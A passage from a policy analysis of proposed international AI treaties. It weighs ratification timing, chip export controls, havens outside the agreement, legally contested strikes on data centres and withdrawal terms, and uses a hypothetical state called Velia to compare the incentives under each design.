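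Taiwan also poses a legal problem because most governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that although Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest doing the same for chips. But chip inspectors would be inside Taiwan's most important industry, rather than the small civilian sector that nuclear inspectors check, and they would be there on behalf of a council on which China had a veto.

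Host states have less to lose. Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models, and large data centres could stay where they are. The hosts would lose contracts for the biggest training runs, though under the conditional treaty even those runs could continue if the models passed their audits.

Parliaments might also object to how the superintelligence draft is amended. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, so the American and Chinese governments could change the duties of every other party without its consent. By contrast, amendments to the London Protocol on dumping at sea usually bind only the states that accept them. But dumping methods change slowly, and an AI agreement that waited ten years for an amendment, as the London Protocol has, would probably be useless.

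### Ratification against the pace of AI

States took a median of 2.7 years after signing to ratify the environmental treaties in Mazzega's study. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In January 2026, it estimated that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other groups later estimated a doubling time closer to four months. Even at that slower pace, task length would double about eight times in 2.7 years, a roughly 250-fold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable.

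More efficient training would also weaken the threshold between signature and ratification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would be a factor of about 19 over 2.7 years. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train when a state signed would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP by the time the state ratified, and a training run using the full 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model much more capable than the negotiators had meant to allow.

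The environmental figures are an analogy, and governments can act faster if they want to. China approved the Shanghai agreement on AI cooperation in less than four months, though the agreement required little of China. A treaty that closed down part of a leading industry would probably take longer to get through the American Senate than through China's legislature.

A delay between signature and entry into force would also encourage companies to finish more large models, an incentive that most older treaties did not create. Under the superintelligence draft, companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement took effect, however large, and could retrain them with up to 10²³ FLOP. A state whose companies were behind might delay ratification until they caught up.

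The draft has no article on how states join or when the agreement takes effect. Requiring only American and Chinese ratification would be quick, but the chip controls would not work without the Netherlands, South Korea and some arrangement with Taiwan. Requiring those states to ratify as well would give each of them a veto over the agreement's entry into force, as the test-ban treaty gave one to 44 states. The comparison is imperfect because a supplier can apply controls without joining. The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China, though no treaty requires it.

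### A data centre for Velia

Velia has cheap electricity and has not joined the agreement. A foreign company offers to build it a data centre with 20,000 H100s, which would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices. Suppose the government would earn $40 million a year from taxes and fees, and a customer who wanted to train models without audits would pay another $20 million. If Velia joined, it would lose that customer and spend $3 million a year on administration. These sums are assumptions chosen to show how the designs differ.

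| Design | Yearly income outside | Yearly income inside |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft | $0, because parties may not supply the chips | $37 million |
| Conditional safety treaty | $60 million | $37 million |
| Certification plan | $10 million, if most customers leave | $37 million |

The conditional treaty would give Velia a reason to stay out, because it doesn't penalize non-parties, and countries outside it could attract business by not requiring audits. Velia would join only if the parties offered it something worth more than $23 million a year. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives, but their list of provisions includes neither. Under the certification plan, Velia would lose most of its customers until it earned a certificate, because its models would have trouble reaching the big markets.

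The superintelligence draft makes joining the obvious choice as long as nobody outside the agreement can supply the chips. If an outside supplier could, Velia would again earn $60 million by staying out. But a data centre of that size could pass the 10²⁴ threshold in about 14 hours, and a party to the agreement might destroy it. If an attack would cost Velia $500 million, a 5 percent yearly risk of attack would mean an expected loss of $25 million a year, slightly more than its gain from staying outside.

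If Velia joined the agreement and later left, it would have to hand over or disable the chips, a drawback the table does not show.

### A few states or all of them

One argument for a small agreement is that a handful of governments can decide who gets AI chips if Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones and ASML is the only source of the lithography machines needed to make those. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states or stop them from building dangerous AI. A smaller group could also agree sooner, and fewer governments could block changes to the rules.

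The opposing view is that states outside the agreement would become havens for AI development. Scher and colleagues share this worry, so they want the rules to apply everywhere, even though they would let two states run them. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too but the rules were not enforced globally, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke assumes a group made up of China and the members of NATO, and still allows for a capable state outside it.

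How soon havens would matter depends on how much hardware a dangerous training run needs. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of about 100 H100s, costing around $3 million, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take nearly 10,000 H100s, costing about $300 million. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

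At first, a small group of states could probably spot the most worrying outsiders. But if the compute needed for training kept falling by a factor of three each year, after a little more than four years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁶ does now. A haven could then hide the necessary chips in an ordinary building. Supporters of a small agreement need the research ban to slow that trend, but a ban that applied only in member states would not slow it.

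Secrecy is unlikely to close the gap. A study of the early nuclear era that Hatz reviews found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, despite its heavy security. AI is probably even harder to protect, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy, unlike a uranium plant.

The NPT supports both sides of the argument. It grew to nearly universal membership after the superpowers agreed they wanted fewer nuclear states, which suggests that a few leading states can start a regime that others join. But India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them. The world has so far survived these four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so on their view even one exception is too many.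 Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or would develop slowly, could reasonably accept a few outsiders in exchange for an agreement that starts sooner.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Under the superintelligence draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. Other advanced chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, would need authorization and tracking. That includes the processors in phones and many of those in cars. The draft does not specify whether the rules apply to chips inside finished phones. If they do, staying out could disrupt a country's whole electronics trade.

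Trade limits worked better for the ozone treaty than for the chemical weapons treaty, and AI chips seem closer to the ozone case because many states want them and few can make them. But the analogy fails in at least two places. South Korea joined the ozone treaty partly to protect its exports of finished goods, while most states outside an AI agreement would export no AI products. They could also get around the ban because the draft lets non-parties rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. A government that only wanted AI for its hospitals and tax office could rent what it needed without joining.

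The parties could also block renting, an option Scher and colleagues mention. This would make membership more attractive, but it would also deprive poor countries of ordinary AI services because their parliaments were slow. States that were only waiting for a legal review would face the same penalty as deliberate holdouts. A grace period for states that had signed would reduce the harm, though some could use it to stall.

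Denying AI chips to outsiders would become less effective if a rival supplier appeared. China already makes some notable AI chips, which is one reason its membership matters so much. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so an outsider relying on an old stock would gradually fall behind, while one with its own chip factories would not. The draft is therefore stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, even between parties.

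Many states would resent the arrangement whatever its practical effects. According to another study in Hatz's review, a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality. Critics have long made the same charge against the nuclear regime. India objected to the NPT because it let five countries keep weapons denied to everyone else. The comparison is partly unfair, because the AI draft would apply the same training limit to all its parties, but only two of them would control the inspectors, the rules and the supply of chips.

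### Attacks on data centres

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions" against anyone, party or non-party, who is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is over. It may not use the article to take territory or overthrow a government.

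The legal basis for using force against a state outside the agreement is doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments reject striking before an attack is imminent. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined it. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it said would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq belonged to the NPT and its reactor was under inspection, whereas a state outside an AI agreement might admit no inspectors.

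Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective action. The strikes show that states sometimes take such action, but they don't show that other states accept it as lawful. Iran was a member of the NPT at the time, so a government might also conclude that membership offers little protection.

The rules would not treat all states equally. Any party could act on "credible evidence", and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacking country's agreement. The threshold for suspicion is also low. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, and about 100 chips running for four months would be enough to exceed them.

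Parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike on their territory, but non-parties would not have, and some might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that states would act against a rival's dangerous project whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that written limits would make abuse less likely. This argument is serious because some researchers already expect states to sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects even without an agreement.

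It is hard to predict whether the threat of attack would bring states in. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty within weeks under threat of an American attack, and then concealed part of its programme. But Syria had used its weapons on civilians, and a state threatened over a data centre would get much more sympathy abroad. Governments that might accept limits on chips could also refuse to sign an agreement that authorizes bombing, particularly if they feared becoming targets.

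### The right to leave

A government may be more willing to join an agreement if it knows it can leave. Finke argues that this matters especially for AI, because a state's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. He recommends that an agreement last five years, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

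The notice period responds to the fear that a state outside the agreement will acquire enough chips to match the leaders and start building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the building was ready. A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had compared. But Finke assumes a frontier-scale data centre. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the superintelligence draft, an outsider would need only a room full of chips and might be ready long before the notice expired.

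Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. Their agreement has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. That state could still be attacked after it left. They want to stop a state from joining, collecting the hardware and then leaving, which is roughly what other governments accuse North Korea of doing with nuclear technology under the NPT. North Korea left despite the penalties that followed, so tough exit terms may not stop a determined state. The analogy may be too pessimistic, because AI chips wear out and the coalition would control the replacements.

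Letting states leave an agreement quickly reduces what each would lose by disarming alone, but it also makes each less sure that its rival will stay disarmed. In the earlier example of two rivals, a state lost 8 if it disarmed alone and needed to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would disarm too. If it could leave quickly, it might lose only 2 and would need to be just over 50 percent sure. A short notice period would therefore bring in a state whose confidence fell from 70 percent to 60, but keep out one whose confidence fell from 90 percent to 40.

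Older treaties give only loose guidance on where that balance lies. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. Russia could not have built a new arsenal in that time, and did not need to. Six months is a long time in AI because it is nearly the entire American lead over China. Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because he assumes some capable state will remain outside. He would omit that right if every such state had joined.
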